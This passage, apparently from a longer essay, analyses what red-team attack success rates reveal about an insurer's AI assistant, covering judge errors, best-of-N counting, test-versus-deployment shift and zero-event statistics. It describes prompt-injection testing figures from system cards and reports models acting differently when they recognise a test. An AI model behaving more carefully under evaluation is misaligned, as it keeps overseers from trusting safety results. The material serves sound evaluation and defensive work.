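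Devanesan objects that calling the figure a credence doesn't solve the real problem of what to base it on. If the group's rate is all we know, both agree that a credence of 3% is rational. But the patient may also have diabetes, smoke or be an athlete, and each fact puts her in a class with a different rate. Devanesan compares this to two drugs whose separate effects we know. When the drugs are taken together, their effects might add up or cancel out, or the combination might do harm. If we don't know how the drugs interact, Devanesan thinks no credence about a patient who takes both is rational.

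The insurer is in a similar position with tool access and Spanish. Devanesan is right that Fuller's proposal does not say which class to use. Fuller does let a doctor start at 3% and update on what else she knows, but she must then know how much the other facts should change the figure. Fuller also concedes that the credence still comes from a fact about the population and does not reflect facts particular to the person.

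But Devanesan goes too far in concluding that no credence is rational when the interaction is unknown. Devanesan also says that anyone who needs to act must have a credence to act on, and doctors often have to act. It seems better to say that several credences would be reasonable and that the doctor should check whether choosing between them would change the treatment.

Devanesan suggests building a causal model of the individual case and matching one's credence to it. For the insurer, this would mean asking engineers which safeguards protect the assistant and whether they work in Spanish. Their answers could rule out some of the figures, but more than one might remain because, as Roth and Tolbert point out, any theory of how something works has to be tested on data, and several theories may predict the data equally well. The question is still open in medicine. UC Irvine's *Epidemiological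 Medicine* (2026), the announcement of a talk by Fuller, lists using population results to guide individual patients' care among the puzzles that need philosophical analysis.

### What the view says about the insurer's assistant

On this view, each of the insurer's figures (2%, 5%, 1% and 0%) is correct for its own class. The sentence "an attack on the assistant has a 2% chance of success" is incomplete because it does not name the class. Yap similarly advises that anyone who tells a patient she has a 60% probability of developing diabetes should describe the group that the figure comes from.

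Some claims about the assistant are still better than others. "Attacks on versions with tools succeeded 1% of the time" names a class but is false. A claim can also name its class and be true but useless. Thorn describes a class made up of the dog Flint and all the dachshunds that die before the age of twelve. Flint is a dachshund, so this class is narrower than the class of all dachshunds. Almost none of its members live to twelve, but that is no reason to expect Flint to die young. Similarly, one could group the next attack on the insurer's assistant with the red team's 100 successful attempts. At least 99% of that class will have succeeded, whether or not the next attack does.

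We can exclude these examples by requiring that we can tell whether a case belongs to a class without knowing its outcome. This does not help us choose between tool access and language, since both are known before the attack. Hájek's account therefore does not settle whether the insurer should buy the €30,000 safeguard, which is worth buying given the 5% probability but not given the 1%.

The view is more useful when the insurer talks to other people. Suppose the developer's sales staff quote 1% and a security consultant quotes 5%. They may be describing different classes, so the insurer does not have to work out who is wrong about the risk. It can ask both for the success rate on versions with tools in Spanish and the number of attempts used to calculate it.

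## Does the deployment belong to the class the red team sampled?

A success rate for Spanish-speaking versions with tools would still describe attacks by the developer's red team. Other people, with their own aims, will attack the insurer's assistant, and the insurer doesn't know how closely their attacks will resemble the red team's.

Strictly speaking, the next attack is not a member of class A, "all attempts", although all four views depend on the assumption that it is. Class A contains 5,000 attempts that one red team made in a test. The insurer can use the table only if those attempts and the next attack both belong to some wider class, such as attacks on this model, and if the red team's attempts are a fair sample of that class.

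### What a success rate estimates

Statisticians use the word "estimand" for the population quantity that a measured rate is meant to estimate, such as the survival rate among all the patients a doctor might treat. Chouldechova and colleagues apply this idea to red-teaming. On their account, an attack success rate is an estimate of a quantity that depends on three things:

- the success criteria, which say what responses count as unwanted behaviour
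- the distribution of goals, meaning what attackers try to make the system do and how often they try each thing
- the conditions, such as what the attackers know, what resources they have and how somebody has set up the system

A red team uses a judge and a list of goals as stand-ins for the criteria and the distribution. If either stand-in is poor, the measured rate can be wrong even after a very large number of attempts. The rate can also be an accurate estimate of something irrelevant. Chouldechova and colleagues imagine a team that counts any response containing the word "hibiscus" as unwanted. That criterion is precise, but the resulting rate would have nothing to do with safety.

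They developed the account to criticise comparisons between systems and between attack methods. The insurer faces the same kind of problem, because it wants to apply a rate from the developer's test to its own service. That is reasonable if the test and the service have the same criteria, goals and conditions. If these differ, applying the rate is like using two-year survival under one treatment to predict three-year survival under another.

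### How the attempts are counted

Chouldechova and colleagues examine a study by Huang and colleagues, which reported a success rate of 89% for a new attack method and 31% for an older one. For the older method, the study collected one response for each goal. For the new method it collected 392 responses for each goal and used an automated scorer to pick out the most promising one, so an attack had close to 392 chances of success. If each try has a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 392 independent tries is

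1 − 0.99³⁹² ≈ 98%

The gap between 89% and 31% therefore doesn't tell us which method works better on a single try.

A second experiment shows how much the results of the two counting rules can differ. Chouldechova and colleagues ran 100 goals under 49 settings of a model, with 49 responses per goal in each setting. In nearly all the settings, about 20% of single responses succeeded, but the share of goals with at least one success varied a great deal. This can happen because the successes can be spread differently across goals. If 20 goals always succeed and 80 never do, 20% of goals succeed however many tries the attacker gets. If every goal has a 20% chance on each try, almost all of them succeed within 49 tries.

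They also collected 50 responses to each of 160 questions from another study, without using any attack method. For 83% of the questions, at least one response counted as a success. The best of the 17 attack methods in that study reached 88% with about as many tries, and most of the others stayed below 60% on the same model. The judges differed, so the figures are only roughly comparable, but much of the apparent effectiveness of those methods may have come from the number of tries.

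It can also be unclear what counts as one trial. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, gives an example from the model card for Anthropic's Claude 2. Testers collected five responses to each of 328 prompts, or 1,640 in total. The model gave a harmful response to four of the prompts, but the card doesn't give the number of harmful responses. If a prompt counted whenever any of its five responses was harmful, there were between 4 and 20 harmful responses, a rate of 0.2% to 1.2% per response. A company would want the rate per response because responses are what users receive.

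Kaur adds that an expert who makes a hundred tries, each informed by the last, has carried out one trial, not a hundred. To repeat the trial, someone would have to start again without knowing what the expert had learned. The insurer can use the 2% in class A as an estimate for the next attack only if "attempt" means the same thing in the developer's records as in the insurer's question. If each of the 5,000 entries is a whole campaign, the chance for a single try could be far lower than 2%.

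### Harmless questions and mistaken judges

Some red teams count responses that do no harm. Chu and colleagues wrote 160 questions, ten for each of 16 categories of content that AI companies prohibit. When they simply asked the questions, between 31% and 52% of the responses counted as successful attacks, depending on the model. In some categories, such as adult content, the figure reached 80–94%. But one question in the adult category asks for tips on using adult dating apps, which no reasonable reading of the companies' rules forbids. Chouldechova and colleagues checked the ten questions on political activities against OpenAI's policy. They found that answering would clearly break the policy for one question, clearly would not for two, and was borderline for the other seven.

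A developer's general list of forbidden content may leave out the harm that matters most to an insurer, such as telling one customer about another's claim. The insurer could then learn little about its own risk from a low attack success rate on that list.

Even with good questions, the judge makes mistakes. Let α be the true success rate, t the share of real successes that the judge recognises, and f the share of failures that the judge wrongly counts as successes. The expected measured rate is

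tα + f(1 − α)

Chouldechova and colleagues use this formula to show that two equally safe systems can have different scores. In their example, attacks on both systems really succeed 50% of the time, and the judge is right about 80% of the responses from each. But it makes different kinds of errors on the two systems, so their measured rates are 0.46 and 0.60. These figures imply that the judge recognises 76% of the successes and wrongly flags 16% of the failures for the first system, compared with 90% and 30% for the second.

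There is some evidence that judges treat systems differently. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a study whose judges often mistook a safe behaviour peculiar to Claude 2.1 for a harmful one, but rarely made this mistake with other models. Other researchers have found that AI judges favour text from their own model.

When success is rare, false alarms matter much more than missed successes, because there are so many failures to misjudge. Suppose the developer's judge recognises 90% of successes and wrongly flags 1% of failures. Solving the formula for α gives

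α = (measured rate − f) / (t − f)

The 5% for versions with tools would then correspond to a true rate of about 4.5%, and the overall 2% to about 1.1%. The true rate for other languages would be zero, since a judge with this error rate would report 1% even if no attack ever worked. The judge might also be worse at reading Spanish than English. If, in other languages, it never counted a failed attack as a success but missed half of the real successes, the true rate in class C would be 2%, which is no lower than the overall average.

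Chouldechova and colleagues recommend reporting the judge's accuracy separately for each system and attack method. The insurer should ask for the judge's accuracy by language too. It could learn more about class C from a few hundred responses that Spanish speakers have checked by hand than from thousands of further attempts scored by the same judge.

### From the red team's attacks to live ones

Even with perfect counting and a perfect judge, the rate would still be an average over the attacks that the red team chose to make. In Kaur's argument, Q is the distribution of inputs in the test, P is the distribution in deployment, and h is a function that is 1 if an input leads to harm and 0 otherwise. The test estimates the average of h over Q, but the deployment's harm rate is the average of h over P. If harmful inputs are extremely rare under Q but make up almost all inputs under P, the test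 will probably find nothing, although the harm rate in deployment is close to 100%. So without an assumption that links P to Q, a test on Q places no upper bound on the harm rate under P.

This is a point of logic, and nobody expects a real deployment to be so unlucky. But the insurer could face a milder form of the problem. The red team may have spent its time trying to get the model to write forbidden text, while real attackers target the payment details.

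Kaur also measured how far apart two such distributions are by comparing the prompts in AdvBench and HarmBench, two well-known collections of harmful requests, with 9,089 questions that real users had asked chatbots. Prompts within the collections had an average similarity of 0.18 on a measure of wording and 0.19 on a measure based on a neural network's representation of the text. The average similarity between the collections and the real questions was about a third of that, at 0.057 and 0.055. On other measures, the two collections were about as far from each other as from the real questions, so they don't give a consistent picture of the prompts a model will face.

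Kaur notes that the real questions were a sample of ordinary use. Requests for harmful things differ from ordinary questions, as expected, but they may still closely resemble real attacks. Checking this would require a large collection of real attacks. Kaur knows of no public one and considers building one a higher priority than enlarging the existing tests. Until then, the measured distance is good evidence that red-team results are a poor guide to ordinary sessions, but it doesn't show how well they predict attacks.

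### Reweighting the red team's results

The most useful linking assumption is that the red team met the same kinds of attack as the insurer will, only in different proportions. One can then correct the rate by reweighting. If r₁, r₂ and so on are the success rates for each kind of attack, and w₁, w₂ and so on are their shares among live attacks, then

live success rate = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + …

Suppose the developer's records show that experts made 1,000 of the 5,000 attempts and succeeded 96 times, or 9.6%. People with no special skill made the other 4,000 and succeeded four times, or 0.1%. The success rate for different mixtures is then as follows:

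| Mixture | Share of experts | Calculation | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| The red team's test | 20% | 0.20 × 9.6% + 0.80 × 0.1% | 2.0% |
| Live attacks, mostly casual | 1% | 0.01 × 9.6% + 0.99 × 0.1% | about 0.2% |
| Live attacks, mostly expert | 60% | 0.60 × 9.6% + 0.40 × 0.1% | about 5.8% |

The model and its resistance to each kind of attacker are the same in all three rows, but the live rate is about thirty times as high with 60% experts as with 1%. It reaches 3%, the break-even point for the €30,000 safeguard, when experts make up about 31% of live attacks. To decide about the safeguard, the insurer therefore needs to know who is likely to attack its deployment. Its fraud department may know this better than the developer's red team does.

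The breakdown by skill also casts doubt on the comparison between classes B and C. If experts made 206 of the 400 attempts on versions with tools, and 47 of the 500 in other languages, we would expect about 20 successes in B and 5 in C, which matches the table. Who made the attempts could then explain the whole difference between 5% and 1%, with neither tool access nor language having any effect. We could not detect this with any of the methods for choosing or combining classes unless somebody had recorded the attackers' skill and compared experts with experts.

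Reweighting works only if the red team tried every kind of attack that occurs in practice. If a share u of live attacks is of a kind it never tried, the success rate for that share could be anything from 0% to 100%. If the kinds the red team tried succeed 2% of the time and u is 5%, the live success rate is between 1.9% and 6.9%, a range that again includes the break-even point.

If the red team did cover every kind of attack, the insurer can set an upper limit on the live success rate without knowing the exact proportions. Suppose it is confident that no kind is more than three times as common among live attacks as in the test. The live success rate then can't be more than three times the test rate, or 6%. The mixture with 60% experts comes close to this limit because it triples the share of the most successful attackers.

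Reweighting also assumes that each kind of attack succeeds as often in the live service as in the test. The insurer's own instructions and filters may change the success rates, and the model may behave differently outside a test. Bengio and colleagues report that models now distinguish tests from real use more often than they used to. In November 2026, Anthropic examined the internal states of Claude Mythos 5.2 during an automated audit. In 43% of the transcripts, it found signs that the model treated the situation as a test and let that influence a choice, up from 35% for the previous version, Mythos 5.1. In the LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that Anthropic gives hardly any indication of the direction or size of the effect on the model's behaviour.

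The audit differed from the kind of red-team test the insurer relies on, so the 43% doesn't apply directly. But if a model is more careful when it suspects a test, the same attack will succeed more often in the live service. Reweighting the test results can't correct for that, because none of the 5,000 attempts took place outside a test.

### What the figures in a current system card describe

Few developers publish enough for anyone to attempt such corrections. VentureBeat compared how safety documents from around spring 2026 covered attacks that plant instructions for a model in material it works with. Anthropic reported results in four settings and for different numbers of attempts. OpenAI reported one score in one setting, and Google published no such test. Kaur's preliminary review of nine documents from leading developers found only one result that gave exact numbers of both harmful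 outcomes and trials.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, dated 1 September, is more detailed than most. It contains success rates from 0% to 57% for the same kind of attack on the same product:

| Figure | The class it describes |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | One attempt from a fixed collection of attacks, in coding, tool use and computer use together |
| 1.0% | Up to 15 attempts from that collection |
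| 9.26% | One attempt in coding by an automated attacker that had trained on the same 40 scenarios |
| 78% (31 of 40) | A coding scenario after 200 attempts by that attacker |
| 56.87% | One attempt at the same 40 scenarios by a stronger attacker |
| 12.80% | One attempt by the stronger attacker with extra detection switched on |
| 0.07% (2 of 2,800) | One attempt in computer use by an automated attacker |
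| 2.64% (29 of 1,100) | One attempt in web browsing with safeguards off |
| 0% (0 of 1,100) | One attempt in web browsing with the strongest safeguards on |

Attack success rates can depend heavily on the attacker. Gray Swan, a security company, built both coding attackers and tested them on the same scenarios, but the stronger one succeeded about six times as often against Fable 5.1. Claude Opus 5 had a lower rate than Fable 5.1 against the earlier attacker (2.68% compared with 9.26%) but a higher rate against the stronger one (90.93% compared with 56.87%). So a company can't assume that the model with the lower rate against one attacker will also have the lower rate against the attackers its deployment faces.

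Anthropic describes its coding and computer-use tests as deliberately permissive. The attacker prepares on the same scenarios that appear in the test and has 200 attempts at each. Real attackers usually don't know how their target is set up, and repeated attempts make them more likely to be noticed, which is a reason to expect lower rates in practice. But there is also reason to expect higher rates, because a model may resist the attacks in the fixed collection and still fail against new ones. Anthropic warns that a fixed collection can give a false sense of security for this reason, even though the attacks in this one had already worked on several models.

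The product's configuration matters just as much. The browsing test without safeguards was run on a version of the product that no customer can use, since Anthropic always runs some of its protections there. A customer who quoted its 2.64% result would overstate the risk, at least for these attacks.

In the coding tests, Anthropic's system passes a request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, when a filter suspects that the request concerns hacking, so the figures may not describe Fable 5.1. The 9.26% success rate in the test with the earlier attacker almost entirely describes Opus 4.8, which handled 95% of the requests that received a valid response. In that test, 9.77% of the attacks on Opus 4.8 succeeded. Fable 5.1 answered only 369 requests itself, and no attack on it succeeded.

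An assistant that answers questions about insurance would probably trigger the filter much less often. The 369 requests that Fable 5.1 answered are a closer reference class, but they are not a random sample of attacks. They didn't trigger the filter, and they may have been weaker or stronger than the rest.

The figures can also change while the model stays the same. The success rate of attacks on Opus 5 in Gray Swan's benchmark rose from 0.2% in July to 0.4% in September for one attempt, and from 2.0% to 4.8% for up to 15. Between the two reports, Anthropic had added nine scenarios and 670 attacks to the results it reports, and the tests now included cases in which an older model took over. Gray Swan had also discovered that the model had used extended reasoning in some earlier coding and computer-use runs that were labeled as not using it. So even the developer can be mistaken about which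 class its trials belong to.

Of the settings tested, tool use is the closest to the insurer's deployment, and none of the attacks in the fixed collection succeeded there within 15 attempts. But the insurer would need to check whether those attacks resembled attempts to change a customer's payment details and whether any were in Spanish. It would also need to check the model version, because Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced the successor to Fable 5.1 on 9 November.

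### From one attack to one session

All of these rates are conditional on an attack. Most sessions with the insurer's assistant will contain no attack, so the probability that a session contains a successful one is much lower:

P(successful attack in a session) = P(the session is an attack) × P(success given an attack)

If one session in 10,000 is an attack, and each attack is a single attempt with a 2% chance of success, the chance that a session contains a successful attack is 0.0001 × 0.02, or two in a million. With the two live mixtures of experts and casual attackers, it would be about 0.2 or 5.8 in a million.

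Two successful attacks per million sessions can describe the same risk as a 2% success rate per attack, though it sounds far more reassuring. If the company has about a million sessions a year and 100 of them are attacks, it should expect two successful attacks and a loss of €20,000 under either rate.

The red team's results don't show how often attacks occur. If one session in 1,000 is an attack, the risk per session is 20 in a million, ten times what it would be if one in 10,000 were. An insurer with an older chat service could use its records to estimate the share of sessions that are attacks, though it would miss attacks that nobody noticed. A new assistant that can change payment details may also attract attackers who had no interest in the old service, and more may come after hearing that an attack has worked.

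Harm can also happen in sessions without any attack, for example if the assistant misunderstands a customer and changes the wrong account. If a is the share of sessions that are attacks, r the success rate of attacks and b the rate of such accidents in the other sessions, the total per session is

ar + (1 − a)b

Suppose accidents happen in ten of every million ordinary sessions, five times the contribution from attacks. Even a perfect defence against attackers would remove only a sixth of the total. Kaur's finding about ordinary traffic is most relevant here. Attacks look so different from ordinary questions that a red team's success rate is a poor guide to b, so the insurer has to estimate b from ordinary use.

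### From a harmful response to harm

A red team's "success" is usually a response or an action in a test, and any harm would come later. When an attacker gets the insurer's assistant to change a customer's payment details, the bank may reject the next transfer, or the customer may notice in time. If one successful attack in four leads to a loss, averaging €40,000 per loss, the average cost of a successful attack is €10,000, which is the figure the company has been using. The developer's red team can't estimate the one-in-four rate from its test, because nobody lost any money in it.

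The difference is greater when the harm is helping someone do something dangerous. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) complain in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* that red-teaming exercises end as soon as harmful content appears, so they don't show whether a person could use it. Reports also rarely include a baseline for what the same person could have done with a search engine. A model that repeats dangerous information available in a public library fails the red team's test but may add very little to anyone's abilities.

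Vaccaro and colleagues propose measuring "harmful capability uplift", which is how much a model adds to a person's ability to cause harm beyond what ordinary tools allow. An experiment should have at least three conditions: people working with ordinary tools, the AI system working alone, and people working with the system. Their measure is the ratio

U = performance of people with AI / performance of people without AI

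A ratio of 1 means the model makes no difference, and a ratio of 5 means people do five times as well with it. If nobody can do the task without AI and somebody can with it, the ratio is infinite. Vaccaro and colleagues treat this as a warning that the model may have made a new kind of attacker possible.

The ratio U is easy to understand, but it isn't enough to calculate expected harm, which depends on the difference between the success rates with and without the model and on how many people try. If a model raises the success rate of novices from 0.1% to 0.5%, and that of professionals from 10% to 50%, U is 5 for both groups. But if 1,000 people in each group try, there would be four more successes among the novices and 400 more among the professionals. An infinite ratio can also come from very little data. If none of 20 people succeed without the model and one of 20 succeeds with it, U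 is infinite, although chance alone could easily produce that result.

Researchers can't ask volunteers to carry out real attacks, so they use harmless tasks that need similar skills. Someone then has to show that performance on the harmless task predicts performance on the dangerous one, which is again a question of whether the two belong to the same class. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest scoring tasks on a common set of features and testing how well results on one task predict results on similar ones.

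Developers have begun to collect such evidence. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes results from an exercise in which people worked on demanding scientific tasks with Claude Mythos 5.2. In one scenario 13 of 16 participants, and in another 14 of 16, said that they couldn't have finished within the allotted 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that the work would take 15 working days to reproduce without the model, compared with 8.4 days for work done with an earlier model. Yet no report had scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. These results are closer to real harm than a count of forbidden responses, but they rely on participants' and graders' opinions of what people would have done without the model.

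The Fable 5.1 card that reports attack success rates also describes a test in which a version of the model with reduced safety training ran simulated campaigns to influence voters. It scored 29.5 and 28.5 out of 32 in two scenarios. Anthropic classified the result as inconclusive, partly because the voters were AI models, and success with them doesn't necessarily mean success with people.

The insurer's losses also have a baseline. Suppose fraudsters who fail with the assistant ring the call centre instead, where 1% of them succeed and each success also costs the insurer €10,000. If all 100 attackers in a year did this, a safeguard that stopped every attack on the assistant would still leave an expected loss of €10,000. The safeguard would then be worth €30,000 only if more than 4% of attacks on the assistant would otherwise succeed, compared with more than 3% without the call centre.

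## What small samples and clean results can show

Suppose the twelve attempts in class D were a fair sample of the attacks the insurer's assistant will face, and the judge scored each one correctly. All twelve failed, but the success rate could still be well above zero.

### The rule of three

If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that n attempts all fail is

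(1 − p)ⁿ

At a rate of 5%, twelve attempts all fail 54% of the time, so a clean result would be unremarkable. The usual upper bound is the rate at which a clean result would have only a 5% chance. Setting the expression equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so for large n the bound is close to 3/n. James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand described this "rule of three" for doctors in a 1983 article, "If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?" *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends it to surgeons who read that an operation caused no complications in a series of more than 30 patients.

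| Attempts, all failed | Upper bound at one-sided 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 12 | 22% |
| 99 | 3.0% |
| 299 | 1.0% |
| 520 | 0.57% |
| 2,100 | 0.14% |

(The interval for class D under Kyburg's rules ended at 26% because it was two-sided, which leaves a 2.5% chance of error at each end.)

The insurer would need 99 clean attempts in class D to rule out a 3% success rate, at which the €30,000 safeguard pays for itself. Even if the true rate is 1%, there is only a 37% chance that all 99 attempts fail. If one succeeds, the insurer needs 157 attempts in total, with no other successes, to rule out 3%.

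As with Kyburg's intervals, the 95% describes the method, not the probability that the rate in class D is below 22%. That probability requires a prior. With a flat prior, there would be a 95% probability that the rate is below 21%. With the prior that partial pooling could take from class B, which is worth 50 attempts and has a mean of 5%, that limit would be about 9%.

An upper bound also makes a poor estimate. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that cautious 95% bounds can backfire when somebody bases a later decision on them, and recommends being candid instead of conservative. If the insurer planned on a rate of 22%, it would expect to lose €220,000 a year and might pay €200,000 for a safeguard, even though the red team's results don't suggest a rate that high.

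*Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* describes two further problems with the rule of three. One is that people may use it only for clean results. Suppose that none of 100 attacks succeeds against one assistant, and one of 100 succeeds against another. Someone who uses the rule for the first and the plain frequency for the second gets estimates of 3% and 1%, and so prefers the second assistant, even though it did worse.

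The other problem is that combining several bounds compounds their pessimism. If a red team makes 300 clean attempts at each of ten scenarios, the bound for each scenario is 1%, and so is the average of the ten bounds. But if all ten rates were 1%, all ten tests would be clean only about once in ten trillion times. Pooling the 3,000 attempts gives a bound of 0.1% on the average rate.

### How narrowing uses up the data

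Two yes-or-no features, tool access and language, divide the red team's attempts into four classes. Each additional yes-or-no feature doubles the number of classes, so ten features make 1,024. Establishing an upper limit of 1% on the rate in every class would take 299 clean attempts per class, or about 306,000 in total. Spread evenly, the developer's 5,000 attempts would come to about five per class, and five clean attempts are consistent with any rate up to 45%. At 299 per class, 5,000 attempts are enough for 16 classes, or four features.

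Very small classes are also likely to be clean even when the risk is not zero. If the true success rate were 2% in all 1,024 classes, about 90% of them would have no successes in five attempts. A salesperson who wanted a reassuring figure could keep adding features until all the successes fell outside the customer's class. The clean result would then be almost no evidence of low risk, even if each feature were reasonable and observable before an attack.

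Larger samples do not completely remove this danger. With 299 attempts per class and a true rate of 1% everywhere, about 51 of the 1,024 classes would still be clean by chance. The 95% confidence applies to a class that somebody picked before seeing the results.

These totals assume that each class is estimated from its own data alone. A pooled model in which each feature multiplies the odds of success by a fixed factor has 11 numbers to estimate instead of 1,024, but it can miss features that are dangerous only in combination.

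### How far a clean result should change a belief

Kaur approaches clean results by comparing two hypotheses about the harm rate: an unacceptable rate p_u and a lower, acceptable rate p_s. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the result under the first hypothesis divided by its probability under the second. For a clean result in n independent trials, it is

Λ₀ = [(1 − p_u) / (1 − p_s)]ⁿ

Multiplying the prior odds of the unacceptable rate by Λ₀ gives the new odds. A Λ₀ near 1 means the test provided hardly any evidence.

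If the insurer compares rates of 5% and 1%, twelve clean attempts give a likelihood ratio of 0.61. Starting from even odds, the probability of the 5% rate falls from 50% to 38%, and the expected success rate falls from 3% to about 2.5%. An insurer that was indifferent about buying the €30,000 safeguard should now decide against it, but evidence this weak can change the decision only because it was so close. If the insurer had initially thought the 5% rate twice as likely as the 1% rate, it should still buy the safeguard after twelve clean attempts. It would need 17 to become indifferent.

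Kaur derives the required strength of evidence from the costs of the two possible mistakes. Let L be the cost of launching an unsafe system divided by the cost of delaying a safe one, and let O₀ be the prior odds that the system is unsafe. A clean result justifies launching if Λ₀ is no greater than

τ = 1 / (L × O₀)

Either mistake about the safeguard costs the insurer €20,000, so L is 1. A regulator who considers an unsafe launch 100 times as bad as a delay, and starts from even odds, needs a τ of 0.01, which means the test must reduce the odds by a factor of 100.

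Solving for the number of trials gives

n ≥ ln τ / ln[(1 − p_u) / (1 − p_s)] ≈ −ln τ / [p_u × (1 − r)]

where r is p_s divided by p_u. Kaur sets r at 0.5 for the following figures, so the acceptable rate is half the unacceptable one:

| What a clean result should achieve | Harm rate 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% | 0.001% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halve the odds of the higher rate | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 |
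| Have less than a 5% chance if the system has this rate | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 | 299,572 |
| Cut the odds by a factor of 10 | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |
| Cut the odds by a factor of 100 | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |

The second row again follows from the rule of three. If the harm rate is ten times lower, about ten times as many trials are needed, because a clean result is likely both at a very low rate and at half that rate.

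AdvBench, a collection of 520 harmful requests, is a good test for some purposes. If none of its prompts produces harm, the odds of a 1% harm rate, as against 0.5%, fall by a factor of more than ten. The same result lowers the odds of a 0.1% rate, as against 0.05%, by a factor of only 1.3, and a system with a 0.1% rate would produce no harm on the test 59% of the time. Kaur therefore objects both to people who dismiss safety benchmarks entirely and to developers who report seeing no harmful responses without working out which harm rates that rules out.

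### The rate below which clean tests are not enough

Suppose nobody can afford more than N_max trials. The lowest harm rate at which a clean result can still provide the required evidence is then

p_min ≈ −ln τ / [N_max × (1 − r)]

Kaur states this as two theorems. For harm rates above p_min, a feasible number of clean trials is enough, and testers can calculate that number in advance, but for rates below p_min no feasible number is enough, however varied the prompts are. With a limit of 100,000 trials, halving the odds requires a harm rate of at least one in 72,000, and reducing them by a factor of 100 requires a rate above about one in 11,000.

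The rates of help with biological or chemical weapons, for example, are disputed and mostly unmeasured, so Kaur doesn't say that such help is rarer than this. If it is rarer, a larger benchmark won't solve the problem, and developers need other kinds of evidence.

The theorems hold for a fixed way of scoring responses. A judge that also counts borderline responses will find a higher rate, which can lift a category above the threshold, but the test then measures a milder behaviour. The threshold also depends on the rates being compared. It is hard to distinguish a rate of one in 100,000 from half that rate, and the difference may not matter to anyone. Distinguishing the first rate from zero takes half as many trials.

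Both theorems apply only when trials are nearly independent. If a model recognises a test and follows one policy throughout, more trials of the same kind reveal more about that policy but nothing about how the model acts elsewhere. Kaur thinks the most important open question is whether attackers who adapt as they go could find rare harms with fewer trials than the formula requires.

### One success against a clean result

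If exactly one of the n trials produces harm, the likelihood ratio is

Λ₁ = (1/r) × [(1 − p_u) / (1 − p_s)]ⁿ⁻¹

With 520 trials and r at 0.5, Kaur's figures amount to the following changes in the odds:

| Higher rate (the lower is half of it) | Clean result | One success |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 13.7 times towards the lower rate | 6.8 times towards the lower rate |
| 0.5% | 3.7 times towards the lower rate | 1.8 times towards the lower rate |
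| 0.1% | 1.3 times towards the lower rate | 1.5 times towards the higher rate |
| 0.01% | 1.03 times towards the lower rate | 1.9 times towards the higher rate |
| 0.001% | 1.003 times towards the lower rate | 2.0 times towards the higher rate |

The two results are equally strong evidence at a rate of about

ln(1/r) / [2n × (1 − r)]

which is 0.133% for 520 trials and about 0.0007% for 100,000. Above that rate the clean result is the stronger evidence, and below it the single success is.

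Kaur uses this to argue, correctly, that clean results deserve more respect than critics give them. But the comparison at 1% is easy to misread, because a clean result and a single success both favour the lower rate there. The expected number of successes in 520 trials is about five at a 1% rate and between two and three at 0.5%, so a single success fits the lower rate better. A single success favours the higher rate only when that rate is below about 0.27%. A clean result is therefore stronger evidence for the lower rate than a single success is for the higher rate only when the higher rate is between 0.133% and 0.27%.

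One reproducible success also shows that the harm is possible, unless the judge made a mistake. A clean result is only weak evidence that the harm is impossible, because a system that can be broken once in a million attempts will nearly always pass. When even one incident would be unacceptable, the question that matters is often whether the harm is possible.

### Why a campaign is one trial

Expert attackers don't work through a fixed list of prompts. Kaur extends the formula to them by using two success rates for the whole procedure: q₁ against an unsafe system and q₀ against a safe one. If the procedure fails in all n independent repetitions, then

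Λ₀ = [(1 − q₁) / (1 − q₀)]ⁿ

Here n is the number of campaigns, not tries, because the tries within a campaign can fail for a shared reason. If the expert starts with a wrong idea about where the system is weak, every try may follow from that mistake. Suppose the twelve attempts in class D had been campaigns of 100 tries each. Counting them as 1,200 trials would give an upper bound of 0.25%, whereas counting them as twelve gives an upper bound of 22% on the share of campaigns that succeed.

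Campaigns can still be very efficient. If an expert breaks 90% of unsafe systems but only 10% of safe ones, one failed campaign cuts the odds that the system is unsafe by a factor of nine. A fixed list of prompts would need about 4,400 clean results to provide equally strong evidence for a harm rate of 0.05% over one of 0.1%.

Suppose another expert breaks 90% of unsafe systems and 85% of safe ones. Five failed campaigns by this expert cut the odds that a system is unsafe by a factor of 7.6, less than one failed campaign by the first expert would. An expert who breaks 90% of both kinds provides no evidence, because each result is equally likely whether the system is safe or unsafe. A high attack success rate therefore doesn't by itself make a red team's results informative.

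Kaur chose these numbers for illustration, and no published procedure comes with measured values. To estimate q₁, a red team has to attack a system with a known weakness, which Kaur calls a positive control. Developers often build such systems but almost never report how often their red teams break them. Estimating q₀ is harder because it requires a system known to be acceptable. The insurer could ask the red team to attack copies of its assistant with the protection on payment details switched off. Twelve failed attempts to break the real assistant would mean much more if the same attackers had broken eleven of twelve unprotected copies. Even then, the estimate of q₁ could be too high for the real assistant if its model is more careful when it suspects a test.

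### Prompts that resemble each other

Even a fixed list of prompts can contain fewer independent trials than it appears to, because authors often write many prompts from one template. If a model refuses one version, it will probably refuse the others. Survey statisticians adjust for this with the design effect,

1 + (m − 1) × ρ

where m is the number of prompts in a family and ρ is the correlation between results within a family. Dividing the number of prompts by the design effect gives the effective sample size. With families of 25 and a correlation of only 0.1, the design effect is 3.4, so 520 prompts are worth about 153.

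Using 153 in the rule of three raises the upper bound for a clean result from 0.57% to 1.9%. Kaur warns that this is an approximation, because the formula for the bound assumes a whole number of independent trials. She recommends modelling the correlation directly. With the beta-binomial model, the same assumptions give a bound of about 1.2%. If the prompts in each family always succeeded or failed together, there would be only about 21 independent trials and the bound would be 13%. If all twelve attempts in class D were variations on one attack, they could amount to a single trial, with a bound of 95%.

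Correlation also limits what the Claude 2 model card can show. Four of its 328 prompts produced a harmful response. If the prompts are independent, the exact 95% interval for the rate per prompt is 0.33% to 3.09%.

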